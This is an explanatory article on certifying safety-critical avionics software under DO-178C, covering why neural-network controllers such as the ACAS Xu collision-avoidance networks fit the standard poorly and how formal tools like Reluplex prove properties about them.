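# Certifying safety-critical control software: readable logic, neural networks and generated code

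## How avionics software is certified and why a neural network fits badly

A controller is the part of a system that turns sensor readings into actions or advice. An autopilot, for example, reads altitude, speed and attitude and moves the control surfaces. Another controller tells a pilot to turn when another aircraft is close. Engineers have mostly written airborne controllers as ordinary programs. Before such a program may fly, an aviation authority must accept evidence that it performs its function safely. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both judge software as part of the aircraft, engine or item of equipment they are approving.

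The evidence usually follows DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The industry bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, publish the standard jointly, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-12C. The first edition appeared in 1982, a complete rewrite followed in 1992, and the current edition dates from 2011, according to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructs the argument behind the standard (Holloway and Graydon, 2018).

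DO-178C was written for code that people specify, read and test. A neural controller, which uses a trained neural network to choose actions, gets its behaviour from data instead. It can easily meet some of the standard's objectives but can hardly meet others. Which objectives apply depends on how severe a failure would be.

### From the severity of a failure to an assurance level

Certification starts with safety engineers assessing how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft and the people in it. They use the methods of a guideline called ARP4761 and grade each failure by its consequences. Under a companion guideline, ARP4754A, the grade determines a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence from the developer. Engineers assign a level to the function and then to the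 hardware and software that implement it, and redundancy in the architecture can affect how they distribute it.

AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report on machine learning by a consortium of aircraft and avionics makers together with the FAA and NASA, points out that safety engineers assign failure rates to hardware but not to software. They assume instead that a design error in the software will not contribute to a hazard if the developer has followed the process for the assigned level. That assumption rests entirely on the development process, not on measured reliability, so it matters a great deal whether a neural network can go through that process.

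### Following one requirement through DO-178C

DO-178C consists of objectives, activities and descriptions of evidence. An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the software's requirements agree with those of the system around it. An activity is a way of getting there. A small invented case makes the chain concrete. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning for loss of fuel supply. The requirement takes five successive forms:

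1. System requirement: the crew shall receive a warning if an engine loses its fuel supply in flight.
2. High-level software requirement: the software shall raise the fuel alert when the aircraft is airborne and either the fuel pressure is low or the pump has stopped.
3. Low-level requirement: every 100 milliseconds, raise the alert if AIRBORNE and (PRESSURE_LOW or PUMP_STOPPED) is true.
4. Source code: a line or two in a programming language.
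5. Executable object code: what the compiler makes of those lines, loaded into the aircraft's computer.

A low-level requirement has to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from it. In the example, a designer added the 100-millisecond figure, which does not come from the system requirement. This makes it a derived requirement, and the developer has to report it to the safety engineers because a design decision made for convenience can create a hazard that nobody has analysed.

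At each step reviewers compare the new form with the one above it. They check whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate and consistent, and whether the source code does what the low-level requirements state. For some of these checks the standard requires independence, which the engineering software company Ansys explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, describes four audits at successive stages, in which outside engineers designated by the FAA, or experts for EASA, examine the plans and results.

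Testers derive the tests and their expected results from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a pressure reading that the sensor could never produce.

Trace data link each requirement to the design and code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Engineers can follow these links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find code that no requirement called for. The standard uses the term "extraneous code" for code that exists only because of an error. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to the changes in the 2011 edition, the developer must remove such code or show that it is absent from the executable and that procedures keep it out of later releases.

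After the requirements-based tests have run, an analyst cross-checks them by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. If no test reached a certain line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. According to AVSI, requirements-based tests and structural coverage together support the claim that the software does what its developers intended and nothing else.

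Holloway and Graydon went through the objectives level by level, and the following table condenses their account.

| Level | Worst failure | What the developer has to show, beyond the level below |
|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | Nothing: the standard has no objectives here |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements that comply with, and trace to, the system requirements; tests covering all of them, including robustness tests; configuration management and quality assurance |
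| C | Major | Low-level requirements, design and source code that pass review and trace to one another; accurate algorithms; tests of the low-level requirements; statement coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Requirements and code that suit the target computer and permit verification; decision coverage; independence for ten further objectives and for the coverage analyses |
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC; a check on any code that the compiler added; still more independence |

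The requirements increase sharply between Level D and Level C. At Level D, the developer has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but certification does not depend on evidence about how the program works inside, as it does from Level C upwards. Holloway and Graydon found that all the differences between Levels B and A concern how much confidence the evidence gives. Level A does not require the developer to show any new property of the software.

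### Coverage on a line of code

The fuel alert is the easiest example for understanding the coverage measures. If A stands for "airborne", B for "pressure low" and C for "pump stopped", the code reads "alert if A and (B or C)". The whole expression "A and (B or C)" is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions.

Statement coverage, which starts at Level C, requires that tests execute every statement. A single test that triggers the alert is enough. Decision coverage, which Level B adds, requires that the decision come out both true and false, and two tests will do. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is the Level A measure, and it further requires the tests to show that each condition affects the decision independently. For each condition there must be a pair of tests in which that condition changes, the others stay fixed, and the outcome changes too. Three conditions have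 eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests suffice:

| Test | A | B | C | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the effect of A, because B and C stay the same and the alert disappears when A turns false. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. The more conditions a decision has, the more tests this method saves compared with testing every combination. LDRA's example has six conditions and 64 possible combinations, but seven tests can meet the criterion.

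The extra tests find real mistakes. Suppose the programmer forgot the pump and wrote "A and B". The program would still pass tests 1 and 2, so a developer who stopped at decision coverage would miss the error. Test 4 exposes it, because the program fails to give the required alert.

Code can pass a set of tests that achieves full MC/DC and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer misplaced the bracket and wrote "(A and B) or C". This version raises a false alarm on the ground whenever the pump is off, which is most of the time for a parked aircraft. Yet all four tests in the table pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line as well. If the tester replaces test 2 with the case where A and B are false and C is true, the new set still meets the criterion for the correct rule (tests 4 and 2 now isolate A), and it catches the mistake. At Level A, a reviewer also reads the line beside its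 requirement and can see the misplaced bracket. The method relies on testing and review failing in different ways.

### Coverage on two neurons

A neural network consists of many small calculations of the same form. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and another stored number called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit example data.

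Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1)

y = h₁ + 3h₂ − 1

A positive y means "alert". For the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, the first neuron computes 6 − 2 = 4 and outputs 4. The second computes 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and outputs 0. The result is y = 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, which means "alert".

A programmer would implement this as a loop that runs the same few lines for each neuron, computing the sum and setting it to zero if it is negative. That "if" is the only decision in the neuron code apart from the loop itself. The test computed above covers both outcomes, since one neuron had a positive sum and the other a negative one. Because the decision has only one condition, MC/DC requires nothing more. The final comparison of y with zero needs a second test, such as x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, which gives y = −1. These two tests achieve full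 coverage to the Level A standard, and a network with a million neurons in the same loop would need hardly any more.

Changing the weight on the second neuron's output from 3 to −3 does not affect the result of either test, because that neuron outputs zero in both. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, however, the original network computes y = 0 + 6 − 1 = 5 and raises an alert, while the altered one computes y = 0 − 6 − 1 = −7 and does not. The tests give both networks the same structural coverage, because it measures only the code, which is the same for every network, and not the stored numbers that make their behaviour differ.

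Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input covered all of a network's code. Researchers have proposed measures that fit networks better. The simplest requires tests to activate every neuron at least once. Goodloe, in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, judges such coverage easy to reach and not very meaningful. In the small example it would help a little, since a test that activates the second neuron makes the altered weight change the answer, but the tester would have to know the correct answer to notice the error.

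It is possible to read the two-neuron network in full. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives four cases, and within each case the output is a plain formula:

- neither neuron on: y = −1
- only the first on: y = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1
- only the second on: y = 3x₂ − 3x₁ − 4
- both on: y = 2x₂ − x₁ − 4

A reviewer could check these four lines against a requirement as easily as they could check the fuel alert. Larger networks are hard to read more because of their size than their arithmetic, since the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each neuron. The networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, small by present standards, have 300 hidden neurons each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Far fewer occur in practice, but still too many for anyone to read.

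### The mismatches that aviation engineers recorded

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. Its first product was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), which compares existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way engineers develop machine learning. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise its concerns and add their own account as engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company. According to their summary, the Statement concludes that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own. Some of the reasons for this conclusion are stronger than others.

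Everything else in DO-178C depends on the requirements, but much of the intended behaviour of a learned function is contained in its training data and not written down as "shall" statements. AVSI asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and concludes that at the current state of practice a training set is not an adequate substitute for one, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will meet. The Statement of Concerns also lists gaps in training data as a source of unintended behaviour. Assurance needs what Goodloe calls an "actionable specification", one precise enough to serve as a basis for tests or proofs. Goodloe points out that no one knows how to write one for telling a hummingbird from a cardinal in a photograph, whereas engineers have built conventional systems for collision avoidance and fuel management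 and can say what a correct output is. The requirements problem is therefore severe for perception and much milder for a network that replaces an algorithm people already understand.

Traceability fails even where the requirements are clear, because nobody can point to the weight that implements a given requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the traceability objectives are not achievable for a learned model. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, instead calls them irrelevant, arguing that neither neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that trace to particular requirements. Calling the objectives unachievable implies that the network has failed a test it ought to pass, whereas calling them irrelevant implies that regulators need a different test for the same purpose. Aviation regulators have begun to define one, called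 learning assurance.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a further reason, quoting a report by EASA and the company Daedalean that describes the link from requirements to implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". That is true of how the weights are produced. The paper also argues that a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs, but this does not apply to the kind of controller discussed here. It happens in systems such as chatbots, which choose their words partly at random. A network with frozen weights and no random step is as repeatable as the fuel alert, so the two-neuron example will return 3 for the input (3, 2) every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise describe the outputs of such models as "neither random nor unpredictable". A tester can therefore repeat any test, but it is hard to know what a passed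 test implies about nearby inputs.

Coverage analysis fails for neural networks in two ways. Structural coverage is achievable but uninformative, as the example showed. Cofer lists missing requirements and insufficient data among the problems that full coverage of a network fails to detect, although coverage analysis is meant to uncover both in ordinary code. Dmitriev and colleagues add that a developer who treats the trained network as the software's low-level requirements must also show that the tests cover those requirements, which is impossible when no one can read them.

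Robustness has a wider meaning for networks than for programs. In DO-178C it mostly concerns abnormal inputs. A network can also go wrong on perfectly normal ones. Cofer separates three questions:

- Generalisation: how does the network respond between its training examples?
- Stability: can a small disturbance of the input cause a large change in the output?
- Robustness in the narrow sense: how does it behave near the boundary of its intended operating conditions?

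Stability is the one that engineers can state exactly. In Goodloe's formulation, a network N that assigns labels to inputs is locally robust at an input x₀, within a distance δ, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀).

This means that no input within that distance gets a different answer. AVSI notes that this matters for certification because networks can fail on changes too slight for a human to perceive, and the existing process relies heavily on human review.

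Together, these problems make unintended behaviour hard to trace and remove. When ordinary code does something nobody asked for, the cause is a piece of code that trace links or coverage analysis have a fair chance of finding. An unwanted response in a network comes from the combined effect of many weights, which also produce the wanted responses, so there is no extraneous part to cut out. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention another source of unintended behaviour that has little to do with learning. Engineers train a network on powerful computers with one set of software and run it on a small avionics computer with another, and the two versions can differ slightly unless somebody controls the conversion.

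AVSI cites an argument by Butler and colleagues that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence that safety-critical functions need when the software is a black box. Architects justify redundancy chiefly as a defence against hardware failures, and three computers running the same faulty network will make the same mistake. Safety engineers who can no longer assume that the software is correct therefore have to rethink the system around it.

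### Is inspectable logic a requirement?

A common summary is that aviation standards demand inspectable logic and that neural networks fail because they have none. The first claim is well supported. AVSI writes that requirements-driven assurance "mandates a high degree of design transparency", and from Level C upwards the DO-178C objectives require low-level requirements, source code, reviews of both and trace links between them. A developer who follows the standard in the ordinary way cannot meet these objectives with a design that no reviewer understands.

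The phrase is wrong at Level D, because the 2011 edition dropped the objectives to develop low-level requirements and source code as certification evidence at this level. According to Pothon, the reason was unrelated to machine learning. Developers wanted to use off-the-shelf software whose vendors do not hand over the source code. Level D developers need not submit source code, but they must still be able to regenerate their software from archived material, which is hard to do without it. Cofer describes Level D software as a "black box" that tests compare with its requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues base their case on this treatment. They place training at the system level, hand the finished network to the software team as a design, and argue that a frozen network can then meet every objective that applies at Level D, because the objectives it would fail apply only at Level C and above.

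DO-178C itself is not compulsory either. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the agency's guidance on airborne software, describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose an alternative, which must meet the same rules and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA decides on it product by product. Applicants who do use DO-178C must meet its objectives, but they may replace the activities it describes with others. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon noticed, with some surprise, that their reconstruction included almost none of those activities.

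Exhaustive input testing, one of the standard's alternative methods, requires no insight into the software's logic. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its own engineers, lists the method among the section headings of DO-178C. The fuel alert would need eight tests. A network with two 16-bit inputs would need 2³², about 4.3 billion, which a computer can manage. With five such inputs it would need 2⁸⁰, which would take about 38 million years at a billion tests per second. Even when running every test is feasible, somebody has to supply the right answer for every input, so the method requires an actionable specification, which many learned functions lack.

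DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C, lets developers use mathematical proof as evidence. Such a proof establishes that a property holds for every input in a stated range. A supplement adds, changes or removes objectives when a developer uses a particular technique, and EASA recognises this one. Researchers at the University of York and QinetiQ had earlier worked on showing that evidence from a proof could be at least as convincing as evidence from tests, and according to Holloway and Graydon, the group that wrote DO-333 considered their results.

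The two-neuron network is small enough for a proof by hand. Suppose x₁ lies anywhere between 2.1 and 3.9 and x₂ anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. The second neuron's sum, x₂ − x₁ − 1, is then at most 2.9 − 2.1 − 1 = −0.2, so that neuron is always off. The first neuron's sum is at least 4.2 − 2.9 = 1.3, so that neuron is always on. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, and the network raises the alert for every input in the range. In Goodloe's terms, it is locally robust at (3, 2) for changes of up to 0.9 in each input. No test set could show this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. The proof also doesn't require knowing what either neuron is for. Software tools can now produce such proofs for larger networks, including those of ACAS Xu.

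The proof has limits that matter for certification. It also holds for the altered network with the weight of −3, because the second neuron is off throughout the range, and it doesn't cover inputs outside that range. The proof also needed a property to prove, and Goodloe suspects that so many research groups verify the same few properties of networks because so few actionable specifications exist. EASA advises applicants not to use a supplement as a stand-alone document, so a developer with a proof still has to account for the remaining objectives at the assigned level, including traceability.

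If an applicant wants to replace those objectives with an alternative means, the alternative has to be equivalent to DO-178C, but nobody has written down how much safety each part of DO-178C provides. Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasoning that leads from a group of objectives to the conclusion that the software is acceptable. In many places they found none in the standard or its official commentary, and could write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient. They also observe that the standard relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements, so it directly ensures only that the software agrees with its requirements. Software built this way has a very good record, but the record does not show which objectives are responsible for it. A regulator therefore has to judge whether proofs and data checks make up for a missing trace link without any measurement of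 how much safety the link would have provided.

### Could weights count as parameter data?

DO-178C also has a provision that seems to suit neural networks. It defines a parameter data item as a set of values, such as a configuration table or a database, that influences how the software behaves without changing the executable code. The developer keeps this item in a separate file and can, under certain conditions, verify it separately. A large table can therefore pass certification even though it isn't "logic" in the ordinary sense. The provision suits a lookup table like the original ACAS Xu design, in which a simple program reads out advice that engineers computed beforehand.

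The conditions are strict. According to the FAA's guide, the high-level requirements must describe how the software uses the data, how the data are structured, and each element's attributes and, where applicable, its value. According to Pothon, the developer first shows that the executable code can handle every value the requirements allow and can withstand data with an invalid structure. The developer then shows that the file itself agrees with its requirements, contains nothing unintended and holds correct and consistent values, and finally that this checking was complete. The committee placed the description of the data among the high-level requirements so that the rules would apply at Level D too.

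Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the idea of treating a network's weights as such a file, even though the weights are an array of numbers that a short, unchanging program reads. They cite section 6.6 of the standard, which requires the developer to verify all behaviour of the executable code that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small set of parameters, but they consider it impossible for a large network because nobody can work out all of its behaviour from the weights.

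An entry in a lookup table sets the output only for its own cell of the grid, or for neighbouring cells too if the program interpolates. An engineer can check each entry against the right advice for that situation, and a program can do this for millions of entries. In the two-neuron network, the 3 in the output formula affects every input for which the second neuron is on, and its correct value depends on all the other weights. A requirement could state that value only by copying it from the trained network, and the check for correctness would then compare the number with itself.

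Dmitriev and colleagues' objection applies to large networks and is weaker for very small ones. The four formulas above fully describe the behaviour of a two-neuron network, so a reviewer could verify all of it. Cofer has argued that networks with a handful of well-defined numerical inputs could eventually qualify at any level up to A, provided the developer rules out unintended behaviour by proof, by other mathematical reasoning or by extremely dense data. That proposal goes further than regulators have so far accepted, and it excludes networks that process images. It also requires people to establish what the weights do across the whole range of inputs, instead of requiring that they can read the weights. People can do this for a table by checking each entry, but for a network the developer needs a specification that covers the whole range and a proof, or something close to one, that the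 network meets it.

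## ACAS Xu's lookup table, its neural compression and the proofs about the networks

The prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are closer than most to the kind Cofer thinks could qualify at the higher assurance levels. Each network has five inputs. Engineers trained the networks to copy a table that gives a reference answer for every situation on a grid. Researchers have since proved properties of the networks by computer.

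### From encounters to a table of scores

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). ACAS X is a newer family of systems for the same job, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft, which engineers flight-tested in 2014 on NASA's Ikhana aircraft. The work on neural networks concerns the part of ACAS Xu that gives horizontal advice. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list its seven inputs:

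- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

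Nobody wrote rules for when to turn. The designers built a probabilistic model of encounters, called a Markov decision process, and assigned costs to bad outcomes, chiefly near mid-air collisions but also needless alerts. A computer then worked out the best advisory for every situation by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and moves backwards. For each situation s and advisory a it computes

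cost(s, a) = immediate cost of a + expected cost of the situation that follows, assuming the best advice from then on.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a turn advisory carries a penalty of 5. Just before two aircraft pass, the risk of a near-collision is 2% if the aircraft stays on course and 0.1% if it turns. The expected penalty is 20 for staying on course and 5 + 1 = 6 for turning, so the system advises a turn. One step earlier, an aircraft that stays on course has a 10% chance of ending up in that situation and a 90% chance of ending up in a harmless one. The expected penalty for staying on course is now 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, while the penalty for turning is at least 5. The system therefore advises "clear of conflict", because it can still advise a turn later if needed.

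The real calculation fills a table with a score for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the scores at the nearest grid point. Because sensors are imprecise, it does this for several possible positions of the intruder, weights the scores by probability, and picks the advisory with the best weighted sum. (The best score is the highest in some papers and the lowest in others, which makes no difference to the method.) If there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each. A compressed version of the table therefore has to reproduce the scores themselves, not only which advisory is best.

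### Why the engineers compressed the table

Dynamic programming produced a table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly. The remaining 120 million grid points had five scores each. At four bytes per score, these 600 million scores occupy about 2.4 gigabytes.

The thinned table was still too large for certified avionics. Older aircraft computers have no formal limit, but Julian and colleagues took 120 megabytes, about a twentieth of the thinned table, as a size that would fit. Modern hardware could easily hold the whole table, but certifying a new aircraft computer is expensive and slow, so the developers wanted something that would run on computers already in service.

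The cost of certifying hardware was one reason to use a neural network. Replacing the table with a network saves the developer a hardware approval, but the software then has all the traceability and coverage problems that the table avoids. The FAA, itself a certification authority, sponsored the research.

An earlier attempt to shrink the table used its symmetries to remove redundant entries, but performance suffered before the table was small enough. Decision trees within the size limit reproduced the original table less accurately than a neural network did.

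### One network, then forty-five

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with seven inputs, six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters. It reproduced the table's scores closely and gave the same advisory at 98% of the grid points. It gave a different advisory at the other 2%, about 2.4 million points.

The networks needed a special training objective to get the advisories right. The usual objective, mean squared error, squares each error and so ignores its direction. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a cost of 10.0 and "weak left" a cost of 10.2. A network that outputs 10.15 and 10.05 is off by 0.15 on each, but it reverses the order, so the system would choose "weak left" and turn the aircraft. A network that outputs 9.85 and 10.35 keeps the order, but its errors are the same size, so both networks have the same mean squared error.

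The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which increases the penalty when the network underrates the best advisory or overrates any other. The increase is four times as large for the best advisory because there are four others. The network matched the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of cases with the ordinary loss, but in 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. Errors among turn advisories are thus considerably more common than the overall figure of 2% suggests, presumably because most of the grid calls for no turn.

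The single network was small enough but too slow. It took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to assess 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, within one second. To speed this up, Julian and colleagues trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of the nine grid values for time to loss of vertical separation and the five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. The system runs only the network for the current combination, so each decision requires about a fiftieth of the computation.

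Published sizes for the result differ because they count different things:

| What is counted | Parameters | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The single large network, at 4 bytes per number | about 600,000 | 2.4 MB |
| The 45 networks as Julian and colleagues describe them, with 45 neurons in each of six layers | about 490,000 | about 2 MB |
| The 45 networks that researchers later verified, with 50 neurons in each of six layers | about 599,000 | 2.4 MB |
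| The same verified networks at 8 bytes per number | about 599,000 | 4.8 MB |

A figure of about 5 megabytes is thus consistent with storing the same networks in a more precise number format. All of these sizes are far below the 120 megabytes available.

The first set of 45 networks did worse than the table. Julian and colleagues ran both through 10 million simulated encounters and then made two corrections, with the following results.

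| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversed turns | Alerts interrupted by "clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After the first correction | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After both corrections | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first correction dealt with a sudden jump in the scores. When the aircraft is already turning and the two straight-line paths would pass within 4,000 feet of each other, the table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict" so that the alert does not end too early. A network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it fits such a jump badly, and trying to fit it also caused errors elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it in flight with a few lines of ordinary geometry, which made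 that part of the controller readable code again.

The second correction dealt with adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight, for example to keep it from ending a strong turn too soon. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the scores of the best and second-best advisories, so these adjustments no longer changed which advisory was chosen when they should have. The researchers retrained the networks on advisories that already included the adjustments.

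In simulation, the final networks seem to have performed about as well as the table. They had slightly fewer near-collisions, but the difference was about 20 in 10 million encounters, which could well be chance. They reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. Julian and colleagues attribute the cases where the networks did better to smoother interpolation between grid points. In one encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision.

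In Julian and colleagues' plots, the advice from the first set of networks looks much like the table's, yet it led to 25% more near-collisions. Only a very large simulation revealed the increase, and even 10 million encounters leave some inputs untested.

### How Reluplex answers a question about a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can close such gaps for particular properties. To prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, the program searches for such an input for which "clear of conflict" has the best score. If it finds one, the property is false and the input is a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

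Most of a network is easy to handle in this way, because weighted sums are linear equations and the limits on inputs and outputs are simple bounds. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can solve such problems. It gives every variable a provisional value, then corrects one that is out of bounds and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every variable is within its bounds or until it finds one that no adjustment can bring within bounds, which proves that there is no solution.

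The ReLU function does not fit this scheme, because it behaves differently for positive and negative sums. Fixing each neuron as on or off and solving a separate simplex problem for every pattern is impractical because there are far too many patterns. Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") instead gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the output after it. It allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily and repairs the mismatch along with the other constraint violations.

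Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two neurons and one output y:

b₁ = x, f₁ = max(0, b₁)

b₂ = −x, f₂ = max(0, b₂)

y = f₁ + f₂

The query is whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero.

1. The output y is below its lower bound, so the program sets it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals f₁ + f₂, so the program raises f₁ to 0.5.
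3. Now f₁ is 0.5 but max(0, b₁) is still 0, so the program raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. Now b₁ no longer equals x, so the program raises x to 0.5.
5. The equation b₂ = −x now requires b₂ = −0.5. Since max(0, −0.5) = 0, f₂ is already correct, and everything fits.

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5 as the example. The program never had to decide in advance which neurons were on.

Repairs alone are not always enough. If x ranges from −1 to 1 in the same network, y cannot reach 1.5, because y is the absolute value of x. But the bounds on the individual variables don't rule out 1.5, since they allow each neuron to output up to 1, for a total of 2. The program therefore has to split the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is on, x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and y equals x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is off, x is at most 0, and y equals −x, which is again at most 1. Neither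 case allows y to reach 1.5, so the program has proved that y stays below 1.5.

In this example, deciding the state of one neuron also settled the other, and the same effect makes the method practical for larger networks. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds determined the states of all the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

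### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that describe sensible behaviour. The times in the table are totals over all the networks for which the check produced an answer.

| | Property, in plain words | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is far away and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
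| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
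| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
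| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory changes to "strong left" even after "weak right" | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" (a different network from property 6) | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing. Of the two violated properties, property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, the developers decided that the networks were right and the property was wrong. The system is designed to favour its previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can legitimately rank last even if the intruder is far away. The counterexamples had revealed a mistake in one of the ten properties, even though engineers understood the function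 well.

The plain-language versions of the properties are also broader than what the researchers proved. Property 5 sounds as if it covers any aircraft approaching from the left. Its formal version covers only distances from 250 to 400 feet and requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees, of exactly opposite. At the highest speeds it allows, the aircraft would close a gap of 400 feet in half a second. A reviewer who wants to count such a proof as evidence therefore has to read the numerical limits. The reviewer also needs a separate argument that the properties together cover the situations that matter, because these ten fall far short of covering the input space.

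Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points for one network. At three of them, no changes of up to 0.1 in the input values could alter the advisory. At the other two, the program found changes of at most 0.05 that did, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. Proof time rises steeply with the size of the range. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Proving robustness around every possible input point at once was feasible only for much smaller networks, because the program has to compare two copies of the network over the whole input range.

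### The same questions in 2026

These properties became a standard benchmark for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The questions cover properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, including a few that Katz and colleagues had left out, and the other six properties for one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found that it was violated in 47.

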